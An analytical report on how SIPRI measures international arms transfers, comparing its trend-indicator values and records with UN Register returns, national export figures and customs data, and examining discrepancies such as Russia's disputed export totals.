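The discounts for used weapons are simple but coarse. A fighter with 500 flying hours and one near the end of its life both count at 40 per cent. Significantly refurbished weapons count for much more. If SIPRI had judged that France significantly refurbished Croatia's four Rafales, it would have valued them at 145 million TIV instead of 88 million, or 65 per cent more. A supplier's description of the work could be enough to change that judgement.

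SIPRI acknowledges that there may be "huge differences" between used weapons, depending on their condition and any modifications, but it still applies the fixed rates. A finer scale would require details of wear and maintenance that armed forces rarely publish, so researchers would have to guess them for most deals. The fixed rates are probably good enough for a country that exports mainly new weapons, and least reliable for one that sells or gives away old stock.

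A larger part of the trade has no TIV because SIPRI leaves out small arms, most ammunition, trucks, most components, repairs, training and other services. *UK arms exports in 2021* (2023), a report by the Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT), objects that military services account for a large proportion of British arms exports. SIPRI ranked the United Kingdom seventh for 2017–21, with 2.9 per cent of the world total, but that figure excludes services such as maintaining another country's aircraft. Perlo Freeman cites a US Government Accountability Office estimate that services make up about a third of the value of American government-to-government contracts.

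SIPRI only partly covers upgrades. If a country buys foreign turrets, engines or radars to modernize old tanks or ships, SIPRI can record those parts, but it does not count labour, software or smaller components. A supplier that specializes in upgrades will therefore have a lower TIV than one that sells new vehicles, even if their customers end up with similar equipment.

SIPRI says public information is too poor to track everything, so it covers only what researchers can identify and count. It has widened its coverage, adding radars in the 1980s and guided bombs and shells in 2007. Gun turrets qualified because they are separate items that appear in open sources. Training contracts may appear in those sources too, but often without enough detail to measure what the buyer received.

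Dmitry Shugayev, who headed Russia's agency for military exports, made a similar complaint in December 2021. He said that SIPRI used a trend indicator instead of actual costs and ignored spare parts and services, according to TASS's *SIPRI's weapons market analysis methods do not reflect reality*. This was a largely correct description of the TIV, but Shugayev was responding to a SIPRI report on the revenues of the 100 largest arms companies, a separate dataset measured in money rather than TIV. He also accused SIPRI's staff of political bias, but the only reason TASS quotes him giving is that they work for a Western institution.

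### SIPRI's separate estimate in dollars

SIPRI also makes a rough estimate of the arms trade's financial value from figures that governments and industry bodies publish. The estimate for 2022 was at least $138 billion, which Wezeman puts at less than 0.5 per cent of world trade. The estimate for 2021 was at least $127 billion, up from $95 billion in 2012 after adjusting for inflation.

SIPRI's *Financial value of the global arms trade* explains how SIPRI fills the gaps in these figures. It uses the value of a country's deliveries in 2022 if the country published it, and otherwise the value for 2021. If there is no figure for deliveries in either year, SIPRI uses the full value of export orders in 2021. If there is no figure for orders either, it uses half the value of the licences issued in 2022, because licences in other countries have tended to exceed deliveries. It doubles Canada's figure,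 which leaves out exports to the United States. For Germany it uses licences because the government's published figures for deliveries cover only "war weapons".

These adjustments are reasonable, but some are very approximate. Perlo Freeman found that the long-run ratio of licences to deliveries ranged from about 1:1 in Sweden to about 10:1 in Hungary, so halving the licences to estimate deliveries could be badly wrong for any one country. China publishes no financial data, which is one reason SIPRI says "at least".

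Other estimates differ even more. For 2014, SIPRI's total was at least $94.5 billion, while the World Peace Foundation reports that the Congressional Research Service (CRS) arrived at $54.1 billion and the US State Department at $188 billion. The two American figures differ mainly because the CRS left out direct sales by American companies, while the State Department counted them using a method that included deliveries to American forces stationed abroad.

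SIPRI's dollar estimate cannot be used to check official declarations because it consists of them. The TIV is also of little use for checking a particular government's declaration, because no government reports its exports in TIV. The number of items in SIPRI's register is a better basis for comparison.

### How a country's rank can change

A country can rank high in TIV and low in dollars. *The financial value of states' arms exports* (Wezeman, Kuimova and Wezeman) lists the export values that governments and industry bodies reported for each year. The comparison below sets the 2016–2020 totals for three mid-sized exporters beside their shares of world TIV in the March 2026 data.

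| Country | Reported arms exports, 2016–20 (billions of 2020 US dollars) | Share of world exports in TIV, 2016–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | 10.8 | 0.9% |
| Sweden | 7.6 | 0.6% |
| Netherlands | 3.4 | 2.1% |

The Netherlands has the lowest dollar figure of these countries but the highest TIV. Türkiye reported more than three times as much revenue as the Netherlands but had less than half the Dutch share of TIV. National definitions of "arms exports" differ, so the dollar figures are not strictly comparable, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Even the total value of Dutch arms export licences issued in those years, $5.3 billion, is below Sweden's reported deliveries.

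Differences in method are the likely cause. Ammunition, components and services can earn a country a lot of money but add no TIV, while used weapons and licensed production can add more TIV than their revenue would suggest. Germany's deals with the United States and Chile show how large the effect can be. At SIPRI's unit values, the 345 Lakota helicopters come to 759 million TIV, about seven times the 102 million for the 146 used Marders. In money, the helicopter deal is more than 300 times as large, at $3 billion against $9.5 million. Leaving out the $2 billion for support reduces that to about 105 times, and most of the remaining gap comes from how cheaply Germany sold its old vehicles.

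## What happens when independent records are compared with official returns

Governments report numbers of weapons to the UN, and SIPRI's register also lists numbers, so a reader can compare the two without TIVs or prices. SIPRI's researchers made a detailed comparison for 1992, the first year the UN Register covered, and later looked for clear errors in the returns for 2013–14 and 2017. They found mistakes by governments each time, and in the 1992 comparison they also found many of their own. SIPRI had no entry for almost half of the exports that governments declared for 1992, and governments left out some deliveries that were already public knowledge.

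### From 800 entries to 143

SIPRI's register for 1992 had over 800 entries, and the UN Register had 192. Laurance and colleagues got 192 by adding the 159 entries on governments' export forms to the 33 that appeared only on import forms, so they counted each transfer once even if both sides had reported it.

Most of the difference came from what the two registers cover. Only 418 of SIPRI's entries were for weapons in the UN's seven categories. For example, SIPRI recorded six armoured recovery vehicles that Germany delivered to the Netherlands, but the UN does not ask about such vehicles. Fewer than 10 per cent of the missiles SIPRI recorded as delivered fit the UN's missile category, which excludes ground-to-air missiles and those with a range under 25 kilometres.

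Of the 418 entries, 78 were for licensed production, which governments do not have to report as transfers. Another 197 were for orders from which SIPRI had recorded no deliveries in 1992. That left 143 entries to compare with the UN's 192.

Even these two numbers are not quite comparable, because a government may combine several types of weapon in one entry, while SIPRI lists each type separately. SIPRI should therefore have more entries than the UN for the same trade, but it had fewer. The number of items is a better basis for comparison.

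| Category | Items in the UN Register, 1992 | Items in SIPRI's register, 1992 | SIPRI's figure minus the UN's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 1,733 | 1,964 | +231 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 1,625 | 618 | −1,007 |
| Large-calibre artillery | 1,676 | 564 | −1,112 |
| Combat aircraft | 270 | 447 | +177 |
| Attack helicopters | 40 | 63 | +23 |
| Warships | 33 | 14 | −19 |
| Missiles and launchers | 67,838 | 1,590 | −66,248 |

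Most of the gap for missiles comes from a difference in definition. About 64,000 of the UN's 67,838 items were unguided artillery rockets that Brazil and Germany had declared by type, and SIPRI does not count unguided rockets. Without them, the UN total is 3,776. The United States also declared 1,212 items for Bahrain and 1,164 for Turkey without naming a type. Laurance and colleagues were confident that most of Bahrain's were rockets and thought that many of Turkey's might be. Leaving out both deliveries as well would reduce the UN total to 1,400, slightly below SIPRI's.

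SIPRI's higher total for tanks does not mean that governments hid any. SIPRI estimated that Spain received 299 tanks from the United States in 1992, but the American and Spanish returns both listed 96. It also estimated that Syria received 252 from Czechoslovakia, while Slovakia's return listed 81. For these two deals, SIPRI's figures exceeded the governments' by 374 tanks, more than the total gap of 231 in the table. SIPRI's estimates are usually too low, but its researchers have to guess how deliveries from a large order were spread over several years, and they probably assigned too many of Spain's tanks to 1992. Syria filed no return, so the comparison does not show which figure was right for that deal.

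### Matches, near matches and gaps

Laurance and colleagues sorted the entries into five classes: weapon types that only SIPRI covers (such as the recovery vehicles), matches, partial matches, deals that appear only in the UN Register, and deals that appear only in SIPRI's data.

Entries in the two registers counted as a match if they gave the same type of weapon and numbers within 10 per cent of each other. The United Kingdom, Brazil and SIPRI all recorded that Brazil received four British L119 guns, but such three-way agreement was rare.

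In a partial match, the registers clearly describe the same deal but give different numbers. For example, SIPRI put the number of armoured personnel carriers for Greece at 50, while both governments reported 150. Sometimes all three sources differed. The United States declared sending 577 tanks to Turkey, Turkey declared receiving 416 from the United States, and SIPRI estimated 300. Nobody had an obvious motive for lying about these tanks, which were part of a well-publicized redistribution of weapons within NATO after the 1990 treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe.

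Some deals appeared only in the UN Register. France declared that it had delivered 175 artillery pieces to Saudi Arabia, a deal SIPRI had missed even though open sources usually covered French exports well. Most of the other deals found only in the Register also involved artillery and armoured vehicles, such as Romania's deliveries to Moldova.

Deals that appeared only in SIPRI's register often involved trainer aircraft that can carry weapons. Switzerland delivered PC-9 trainers to Thailand, Brazil delivered Tucanos to Colombia and Czechoslovakia delivered L-59 jets to Egypt, but neither the exporters nor the importers declared them.

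An annexe to the study lists the comparison result for every entry on the governments' forms. The totals for the 159 export entries are as follows.

| Result of comparing a declared export with SIPRI's register | Entries |
|---|---|
| SIPRI had the same or a similar entry | 16 |
| SIPRI had the deal, but with a different number, type or year, or as licensed production | 45 |
| SIPRI had no record of the deal | 73 |
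| SIPRI does not count that kind of weapon | 10 |
| The government's description was too vague to compare | 15 |

SIPRI's register confirmed only 10 per cent of the declared exports. Comparing exporters' returns with importers' returns confirmed 27 per cent of all transfers.

Most of the 73 deals that SIPRI missed were small. Forty-seven were for ten items or fewer, and a few were old British vehicles and guns going to museums. But SIPRI also missed the French guns and Bulgaria's 210 artillery pieces for Syria, which are the kind of delivery the Register was set up to reveal. SIPRI would probably do better today. Wezeman wrote in 2019 that most international transfers of major arms are widely known from sources other than the Register.

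### Why accurate records can disagree

Two records of the same transfer can differ without either being wrong, because the UN lets each government decide when a transfer takes effect. Germany declared a submarine for South Korea in 1992 because the parties had signed the necessary documents that year. In early 1993 the submarine was still on sea trials in the North Sea and the Baltic, under the German flag. South Korea left it out of its return for 1992, and SIPRI planned to record it in 1993. The same problem can arise within a single entry. Pakistan and China both declared 97 Chinese tanks for 1992, but Pakistan added in a comment that 33 of them had arrived at the beginning of 1993.

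Governments also disagree about whether a loan is a transfer. Greece declared that it had received seven warships from the United States in 1992 and noted that they were leased, but the United States declared only one. Wezeman says the likely reason is that the United States does not report leased or lent weapons to the Register because it still owns them, while importers often do report them. The Greek figure is the better guide to which ships the Greek navy could use.

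Independent records and official returns can also disagree about licensed production, because the work done by factories abroad ranges from making most of the parts to assembling a kit. Belgium and Italy both reported ten A-109 helicopters as a transfer from Italy, but SIPRI treated the order as licensed production because Belgian workers assembled the helicopters.

The trainer aircraft are missing because the UN's definition of combat aircraft is loose. It leaves out basic trainers unless they are designed, equipped or modified to use weapons, so officials must judge whether a trainer that could carry bombs is "equipped" to do so. South Korea declared its British Hawk trainers, adding that they were "for training purposes only", and New Zealand declared Italian jets that it described as trainers capable of modification. Switzerland, by contrast, reported no exports. Laurance and colleagues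 thought such aircraft posed no great threat to neighbouring countries, but noted that Iraq, Guatemala and Myanmar had used armed Swiss trainers extensively against insurgents.

### SIPRI's own mistakes

SIPRI also recorded some deliveries that had not taken place, such as the 36 Skyhawks to Argentina. Another entry in the annexe, which has Germany delivering 46 F-4F Phantom fighters to Turkey in 1992, also looks like a mistake, though SIPRI put no brackets around the number delivered. Germany and Turkey both filed detailed returns listing 11 RF-4E reconnaissance Phantoms and no F-4Fs. SIPRI also had 46 RF-4Es on order for Turkey, so its researchers may have entered one deal twice.

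If so, the Skyhawks and Phantoms together account for 82 of the 177 combat aircraft by which SIPRI's total exceeded the UN's. Laurance and colleagues presented SIPRI's higher total as a sign that governments had not reported everything. The unreported trainers support that interpretation, but a large part of the gap was probably SIPRI's own error.

### Did any government cheat?

Laurance and colleagues concluded three times that there was no evidence that governments had deliberately filed false returns. They attributed the mismatches to honest mistakes, different definitions and different dates, though they allowed that a few governments might have been "stretching the limits".

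Considerable evidence suggests that these disagreements were not generally attempts to mislead. Many of the largest were between allies who had nothing to hide from each other. Germany declared thousands of rockets for the United Kingdom, France and Italy, but France and Italy declared none. Some governments also declared deals that outsiders did not know about. China declared 106 artillery pieces for Iran, which it probably would not have done if it had wanted to use the Register to mislead.

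However, the comparison was a weak test for cheating because it could reveal an omission only if the deal had already become public. If France had left out its 175 guns for Saudi Arabia, nobody would have suspected an omission, because SIPRI had no record of the guns and Saudi Arabia filed nothing. The study therefore provides little evidence about deals that both governments wanted to keep secret.

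Honest and dishonest uses of a loose definition are also hard to tell apart. An official who wanted to hide a sale of armed trainers could classify them as basic trainers, and the return would look the same as one from an official who believed they were basic trainers.

The general explanations do not obviously fit every case. SIPRI estimated that Czechoslovakia delivered 100 T-55 tanks to Peru in 1992, but Peru, the Czech Republic and Slovakia all filed returns that did not mention them. A T-55 is a battle tank, so a loose definition cannot be the reason. SIPRI may have got the date wrong or recorded a delivery that never happened, which seems more likely than three governments leaving out the same 100 tanks. The study does not explain this entry, so its claim that "all the discrepancies can be explained" is too strong.

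Herbert Wulf, who co-wrote the study, had also advised the UN panel that developed the reporting procedures, so he had some stake in the Register's success, although the study openly discusses the Register's faults. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the public record for 1992 contained no clear case of a government inventing or concealing a transfer.

### The returns for 2013 and 2014

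Laurance and colleagues expected many of the problems with dates to disappear once the Register had run for three or four years, but they were still there two decades later. In September 2015, when many governments had yet to report, SIPRI reviewed the returns for 2013 and 2014 and found errors by two of the largest exporters.

The United States declared that it had delivered 20 F-16 fighters to Egypt in 2013. Egypt had ordered 20, but only eight had arrived when the United States suspended most of its military aid to Egypt that year, and the other 12 did not arrive until mid-2015. The return made Egypt's air force look stronger than it was, in a year when the widely reported suspension gave outsiders particular reason to watch American arms supplies to Egypt. SIPRI does not say how the error arose, but someone may have copied the size of the order instead of the number delivered.

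Other American errors made the figures too low. The United States left out 12 F-16s delivered to Oman in 2014 and two missile-armed ships handed over to Egypt in 2013. It also left out five new P-8I maritime patrol aircraft delivered to India, though it declared their anti-ship missiles, and India's return omitted the aircraft too. Yet the United States included five old patrol aircraft for Pakistan that were probably still in America awaiting upgrades.

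These gaps look more like the result of an incomplete list of deliveries, or inconsistent decisions about what to report, than of secrecy. All the missing American transfers had appeared in other sources, including publications by the Pentagon, the State Department or the manufacturers. The return also listed two unarmed transport aircraft, which the Register does not cover, but omitted about 30 similar or larger ones.

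The United Kingdom's return for 2014 listed eight Typhoon fighters for Saudi Arabia, while the manufacturer, BAE Systems, reported delivering 11. The British government explained elsewhere that it reports an annual average based on export licences valid for several years, rather than actual deliveries. If a licence covered 24 aircraft over three years, for example, the government would report eight a year even if the factory delivered five, eight and 11.

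Such a figure can match total deliveries over the life of a licence even if it is wrong for every year. It is also not the figure that states are meant to report to the Register. The explanation makes deception less likely, but it also means that a British figure of this kind is not a reliable guide to when aircraft arrived. A fair comparison would add up deliveries over the whole licence period.

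Some deals are missing altogether, which averaging cannot explain. The United Kingdom did not declare any of the three Khareef warships it delivered to Oman in 2013 and 2014. It had also never declared any Storm Shadow cruise missiles for Saudi Arabia, even though BAE Systems publicly reported that deliveries were continuing in 2013. Only two of the 35 entries in the British list of 2014 exports were for military users. Most of the rest were scrapped ships, or vehicles and aircraft from the 1940s and 1950s for museums and collectors.

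SIPRI found errors in some countries' returns, but those from Ukraine and Turkey seemed to agree with other sources and added new information. The United States and the United Kingdom have far larger governments than Ukraine, so a lack of staff is unlikely to be the main reason for the errors in their returns.

### The returns for 2017

The returns for 2017 had similar gaps. According to Wezeman, Russia delivered up to 15 MiG-29M fighters and up to 15 Ka-52 attack helicopters to Egypt that year. Russian media, the manufacturer and the Russian president's office reported the deliveries, but Russia left them out of its return and Egypt did not file one. The Register clearly covers both types, since they are modern combat aircraft designed to carry weapons.

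The United States left out three AH-64E attack helicopters for Indonesia, in addition to the 18 for South Korea. Indonesia did not file a return either.

Sometimes a government declares a transfer but openly withholds the quantity. China declared that it had exported missiles or launchers to Pakistan in 2017 but entered the quantity as "Not declared", and Sweden marked its quantities as "Classified". Wezeman suggests that governments are more secretive about missiles because missiles are ammunition, and the size of a stockpile reveals how long a country could keep fighting. Other states can still learn from such an entry that a transfer took place and where to look for more information, whereas they get no warning if the entry is missing.

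Official returns can also improve the independent record. France's return for 2017 listed more than 600 armoured combat vehicles for nine countries. Open sources had already revealed many of the contracts, but not how many vehicles France had delivered. Without the return, SIPRI would have had to estimate the numbers.

### Later comparisons and a repeated omission

No published comparison since 1993 has gone through every entry as *Arms Watch* did. Later studies are narrower or give only general findings. In *Transparency in arms transfers*, a SIPRI yearbook section on the returns for 2018, Bromley and Wezeman mention numerous cases in which a government had reported a transfer elsewhere, such as in its national export report, but not to the UN. They attribute some of these to differing definitions. In others, the government had failed to report a transfer that the Register clearly covered.

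*Transparency in Armaments in South East Asia* (Wezeman, George and Wezeman, 2024) compared three decades of returns from that region with open sources, including other governments' returns. It found that every reported import and export gave the number of items, and that no South East Asian government seemed to have systematically left out all its trade with a particular country. This is reassuring, but checking for such complete omissions would not catch a government that left out one delivery in five.

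The same test did reveal omissions by Russia. Wezeman and colleagues note that Russia has never reported any arms exports to Algeria or Egypt, although other public sources, including official Russian ones, clearly identify them. Russia's failure to report aircraft for Egypt in 2017 was therefore part of a long pattern.

A clerical error or a dispute over dates might explain one missing delivery, but neither plausibly explains why Russia left out the same two customers for about thirty years. This is the strongest evidence in any of these studies that a government omitted transfers on purpose, but it does not show why. Algeria and Egypt may have asked for confidentiality in their contracts, or Russia may have had its own reasons. Russia is unlikely to have hoped to keep the sales secret if its own officials were announcing them. Because the Register is voluntary, leaving out a customer breaks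 no legal obligation, but it misleads anyone who assumes the return is complete.

Comparison also becomes harder when a return lacks detail. *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* (Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin 2022) notes that China and Russia give only the number of items in each category. Russia declared 12 combat aircraft for Vietnam in 2021, for example, without naming the type. If SIPRI had recorded two orders for different aircraft, the return would not show which of them Russia had delivered.

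### When both records name the wrong country

Even when the records agree, a weapon may not have reached its declared user. Ukraine declared deliveries of tanks, artillery and small arms to Kenya in its return for 2007. In 2008 pirates seized a ship carrying more Ukrainian weapons to Kenya, which drew attention to the trade. According to Holtom and colleagues, journalists and arms specialists working with the UN then established that at least some of the weapons had gone on to South Sudan.

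An independent compiler who relied on the contract or on official statements would also have recorded Kenya as the recipient, and the match would have looked like confirmation. Only an accident and an investigation revealed the real destination. The return was still useful because it publicly recorded Kenya as the recipient, so people could hold the Kenyan government to account for what had happened to the weapons. Ukraine may have reported the sale in good faith, since the findings about the destination do not by themselves establish what Ukrainian officials knew when they filed the return.

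### Do governments correct their returns?

SIPRI has changed its records because of official returns, but these studies include no example of a government correcting a return because of SIPRI's records. Britain came closest to responding when it explained how it calculates its averages, but it defended the figure and did not replace it. Researchers had criticized the quality of the returns since the Register's early years, and Wezeman concluded in 2019 that it had improved little or not at all.

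Part of the reason is that nobody is responsible for asking governments about discrepancies. The procedures governments agreed for the Register's first years gave states no specific way to question each other's figures, and Laurance and colleagues expected them to use ordinary diplomacy instead. Such conversations take place, but Holtom and colleagues say they are usually confidential. A government may therefore have explained a discrepancy to another state, or admitted a mistake, without changing the public Register.

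## What open sources miss, and which other compilations see it

A weapon can be missing from SIPRI's database because SIPRI's rules exclude it or because its researchers found no reliable report of it. Anyone who uses the database to check a declaration needs to know which reason applies. If a government declares 5,000 rifles, their absence from the database is no reason for suspicion, because SIPRI does not count rifles. The absence of a declared frigate would be much stranger, because a frigate is hard to deliver without anyone noticing.

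Other compilers have filled some of these gaps with customs records, unpublished government data, or weapons that investigators examined in war zones.

| What SIPRI's database lacks | Cause | What partly fills the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Small arms and their ammunition | SIPRI's rules | Customs records |
| Guns and mortars under 100 mm | SIPRI's rules | The UN Register, which has asked for those of 75 mm and above since 2003 |
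| Most components and services | SIPRI's rules | National export reports, US government estimates |
| Smuggled weapons | SIPRI's rules | Field teams that trace recovered weapons |
| Exact numbers of missiles and light armoured vehicles | Too little public information | Detailed official returns |
| Exact delivery dates | Too little public information | Official returns, manufacturers' reports |
| Deals that both governments conceal | Too little public information | US government estimates, field teams |

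### What SIPRI's rules exclude

SIPRI leaves out small arms and light weapons, except for portable guided missiles. It also leaves out unguided rockets and bombs, and most artillery under 100 mm. If a government correctly declares 82 mm mortars to the UN, SIPRI's data will therefore have no matching entry. SIPRI excludes such weapons because they are numerous and cheap, and individual deliveries seldom make the news.

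Components and services are easier to find in national export reports, which usually give their value. The European Union also collects figures from its members, broken down by recipient and by 21 categories of equipment. However, these reports have a large gap because "open" licences, unlike standard ones, allow any number of deliveries and have no stated value. According to Perlo Freeman, the United Kingdom issued 33 standard licences for Saudi Arabia worth £836 million in the second quarter of 2017. It also issued or amended 11 open licences for the country, which covered 216 kinds of equipment in unlimited amounts.

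CAAT's *Info on the arms trade* (2021) concludes that Britain's standard licences may show only about half of its arms trade. Those licences came to £47 billion for 2008–2019, while the government put the value of export contracts for 2009–2018 at £82 billion. The comparison is approximate because the periods differ and a contract is not the same as a licence.

Some services do not appear in any compilation. When an American company sells training or maintenance directly to a foreign government, it does not have to report the delivery, and customs officers have no goods to record. Perlo-Freeman concluded in 2018 that nobody collected data on these exports.

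SIPRI also requires that the supplier hand over the weapons voluntarily. It excludes captured weapons, weapons from defectors, and illegal deliveries that the supplier's or recipient's government did not authorize. Its data therefore do not measure smuggling. (Lists of authorized chip exports have the same limitation, so researchers have to estimate chip smuggling separately.)

SIPRI does count some unlawful transfers. The UN Security Council has banned North Korea from exporting arms, but SIPRI counts the artillery and missiles that North Korea sent to Russia, because both governments wanted the transfer. If a dealer had smuggled out the same weapons with forged papers, SIPRI would have excluded them.

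### What SIPRI tries to count but often misses

SIPRI's researchers believe they find the great majority of deals in the categories they cover, according to Perlo Freeman. They have the most trouble with missiles and lighter armoured vehicles, which armies buy in large numbers at a low price per item. The size of the order may be secret, and even when it's public, the researchers often have to guess how quickly the factory is delivering.

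Suppose an army orders 300 vehicles over five years, and SIPRI assumes 60 deliveries a year. If the factory delivers 20, 40, 60, 80 and then 100, SIPRI's figure will be three times the actual number in the first year and 40 per cent below it in the last, although its total will be correct. A government that accurately declared 20 vehicles for the first year would seem to have hidden 40. Comparing totals for the whole contract is safer, as with Britain's averaged returns.

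Information on ships and large aircraft is much better because there are fewer of them, they carry individual numbers, and they need ports or airfields that outsiders can watch.

Secrecy causes a different problem, because it can hide an entire deal. Such secrecy is common in wars, especially in Africa. George and colleagues identified at least five states that supplied major arms to Sudan's army in 2021–25: Belarus, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The army also got combat aircraft from an unknown supplier, which shows that secrecy can hide the source of even an easily spotted weapon.

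### What the data on the war in Ukraine leave out

Almost none of the enormous quantity of artillery ammunition used in the war in Ukraine is in SIPRI's database. SIPRI counts the howitzers that other countries gave Ukraine and the guided shells, which it classes as missiles, but not the ordinary shells that the same howitzers fire. A photograph in Cohen and Allen's *Ukraine arms transfers still tracked after US State Dept. kills report* shows an American airman checking pallets of 155 mm shells for Ukraine in April 2022. SIPRI's rules exclude those shells unless they were guided.

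The same rule affects the figures for Russia. SIPRI credits Russia with only 0.4 per cent of world imports of major arms in 2021–25, a figure that includes attack drones from Iran and artillery and missiles from North Korea. South Korean and Western officials say that North Korea also sent large numbers of artillery shells, which SIPRI does not count, so Russia's share is a poor guide to how much foreign suppliers helped its army.

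SIPRI counts one-way attack drones as missiles, but it counts other drones only if they weigh at least 150 kg when loaded. This excludes the small quadcopters that both armies use for scouting, which are far below that limit. SIPRI also leaves out the tanks that each side has captured from the other, because those transfers were not voluntary.

Secrecy has also hidden some transfers that SIPRI's rules include. George and colleagues report that the United States became notably more secretive in 2025 about its arms exports to Ukraine, which made them hard to estimate reliably. Ukraine received 9.7 per cent of the world's imports of major arms in 2021–25, and the United States supplied 41 per cent of that, so American deliveries to Ukraine made up about 4 per cent of the world total.

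SIPRI's data show that Ukraine received much less in 2025 than in 2023 or 2024, which George and colleagues attribute largely to a cut in American aid. Public information indicates such a cut, but unannounced deliveries could also explain some of the apparent fall. An estimate for 2025 is therefore weaker evidence than one for 2023.

### Russia's dispute with SIPRI

Russian officials have disputed SIPRI's figures for years. In 2019, when SIPRI reported a fall in Russian exports, the state corporation Rostec replied that there were "big questions" about the method and that sales had grown throughout the decade, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia remains second largest arms exporter despite sales drop*. Rostec owns Rosoboronexport, the state agency that handles most of Russia's arms exports.

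SIPRI's data and Russia's official claims now differ by much more. According to SIPRI, the volume of Russia's arms exports fell by 64 per cent between 2016–20 and 2021–25, and its share of the world total fell from 21 to 6.8 per cent. Russia was the only one of the ten largest exporters whose exports fell. But in January 2026 President Vladimir Putin said that Russia had supplied arms to more than 30 countries in 2025 and earned over $15 billion, as Reuters reported in *Putin praises Russian military exports despite Western pressure* (2026). That would be close to the level before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to Defense News' *Russia claims $15 billion in 2025 arms exports with focus on Africa* (2026).

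Russian objections to open-source estimates rest mainly on secrecy. Rosoboronexport argued in a statement quoted in TASS's *Rosoboronexport rejects information on Russia’s loss of positions in global arms exports* that it rarely discloses contracts, and only if the customer agrees, so researchers who rely on open sources cannot have complete data. Igor Korotchenko, who directs the Centre for Analysis of World Arms Trade in Moscow, gives a fuller version of this argument in Military Africa's *SIPRI’s Russian Arms Export Data Questioned for Accuracy* (2024). A 2017 US law threatens sanctions against countries that buy Russian weapons, which gives buyers a reason to keep quiet. After the invasion of Ukraine, Russia also stopped publishing details of its export contracts and reporting to the UN. Korotchenko concludes that Russia's exports have not shrunk, but that less information about them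 is available.

SIPRI partly accepts the point about secrecy. George and colleagues attribute much of the fall to lower exports to Algeria, China and Egypt, but say their estimate for Algeria may be too low. Russia's revenue also includes ammunition, spare parts and services, which SIPRI does not count, so its revenue could fall less than its deliveries of major arms.

But Algeria alone cannot explain the fall in Russia's exports. According to SIPRI, Algeria accounted for 4.3 per cent of world arms imports in 2016–20 and 0.9 per cent in 2021–25. Even if Algeria's imports had not fallen at all, and every weapon SIPRI missed was Russian, Russia's exports would still have fallen by about half.

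Sergey Chemezov, the head of Rostec, gave a similar figure in late 2025. He said that revenue from arms exports had halved since 2022 because Russia had needed most of its production for its own army, according to Kyiv Post's *Russian Arms Exports Dip by Half, Arms Exec Admits*. This is the best evidence on the question, since Chemezov is in a position to know and had no obvious reason to understate the figure. His statement is hard to reconcile with Putin's announcement a few weeks later.

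The Russian totals may also not measure deliveries. Korotchenko estimated annual exports by dividing Russia's order book of about $55 billion by an assumed average contract length of four years, which gives $13.75 billion. Defense News reports that the Russian government claimed exactly that figure for 2024. For 2025, TASS's *Rosoboronexport’s foreign currency revenue exceeds $15 bln in 2025* gives an order book of more than $60 billion and revenue of more than $15 billion, again a ratio of four to one.

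Two matches could be a coincidence. But if officials did calculate revenue this way, their figures show what customers have ordered, not what Russia has shipped. Undelivered aircraft stay in the order book, so the figures would be the same even if the factories delivered nothing. Rosoboronexport also handles only part of Russia's exports (over 85 per cent, according to Defense News), yet the revenue it reports equals Putin's total, so the figures are at least heavily rounded.

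Some Western estimates are much lower than SIPRI's data suggest. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, calculated that Russian exports may have fallen from $14.6 billion in 2021 to about $3 billion in 2023. *Rosoboronexport's International Arms Sales Status Uncertain* (Daly, 2026), which Jamestown published, attributes these figures to SIPRI and cites Defense News. But Defense News attributes them to Jamestown, and SIPRI measures arms transfers in TIV, not dollars. A reader who saw only Daly's article could easily mistake Jamestown's estimate for an independent SIPRI figure.

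Some of the secret sales are likely to come to light. Daly describes leaked Russian documents that list an Iranian order for 48 Su-35 fighters, after an Iranian member of parliament had confirmed only 20. A video that appeared in February 2026 reportedly showed a Russian Su-57 in service with Algeria's air force. If SIPRI can verify such reports, it will raise its figures for Russia in later releases.

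Russia's arms exports have almost certainly fallen a great deal, though perhaps by less than 64 per cent. Nobody outside the Russian government can check the $15 billion claim, because Russia has not published a list of the customers or weapons it covers.

### Small arms in customs records

Customs data are much more useful for small arms than for military aircraft and warships, because guns and ammunition have their own trade codes. The Norwegian Initiative on Small Arms Transfers (NISAT) used customs data and official reports to build its *Small Arms Trade Database*, which contains 1,389,355 records of transfers between some 250 states and territories from 1962 to 2015.

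NISAT was valuable because governments told the UN so little. The UN began inviting governments to report their small arms transfers in 2003, and *Transparency in Transfers of Small Arms and Light Weapons* (Holtom 2008) examined the first four years of reports. Fifty states reported almost a million weapons between them, but other sources showed this was a fraction of the trade. China, Russia and the United States did not take part. Norway, Spain and Ukraine did not report either, although they had published information on their small arms transfers elsewhere. At least six of the reporting states based their figures on export licences, which may never lead to a delivery.

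NISAT's records are easier to audit than SIPRI's because most of their sources are official documents. NISAT does not guarantee their accuracy and advises users to check the original source before publishing. The records' main weakness is that they contain only what someone declared, so they miss smuggling and any data a government withholds.

Lebacher, Thurner and Kauermann (2019), in *Censored Regression for Modelling International Small Arms Trading*, tried to find undeclared trade in NISAT's data by fitting a model to the recorded trade among 59 countries (3,422 possible pairs of exporter and importer) in each year from 1993 to 2014. The model predicts more trade between two countries if they are close together, if the importer has a large economy and if they have traded small arms before. It also uses the exporter's sales to all other countries, the importer's purchases from all other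 countries, and the importer's sales to the exporter.

For each pair of countries with no recorded trade, the model estimates the probability that they did trade. Lebacher and colleagues flag the pair as potential under-reporting if that probability is above a threshold, which they chose to balance missed cases against false alarms.

They tested the method on artificial data from which they had deleted some of the trade. In half of the simulations, the model found at least 95 per cent of the deleted transfers, and it never found less than 74 per cent. But in a typical simulation, about a quarter of its flags were wrong. In the real data, Russia and Turkey had the most suspicious gaps, and Brazil, Israel and China also scored high. So did several Western European countries, including Belgium, Sweden and France.

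Lebacher and colleagues say that these flags do not prove under-reporting, and the method probably works less well in practice than in the simulations. They deleted transfers at random, whereas governments hide particular deals for particular reasons. They also generated the artificial data with the same kind of model they were testing. And two countries that look like natural partners may have a political reason not to trade, in which case the model would wrongly flag the lack of trade as concealment. The flags are best used as a list of places to look for other evidence.

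Nobody can extend this work with newer NISAT data because NISAT ran out of money and stopped updating its database in October 2017. According to NISAT's website, this was the only online global database of small arms transfers, so the end of updates left a gap for every year after 2015.

### Estimates by the US government

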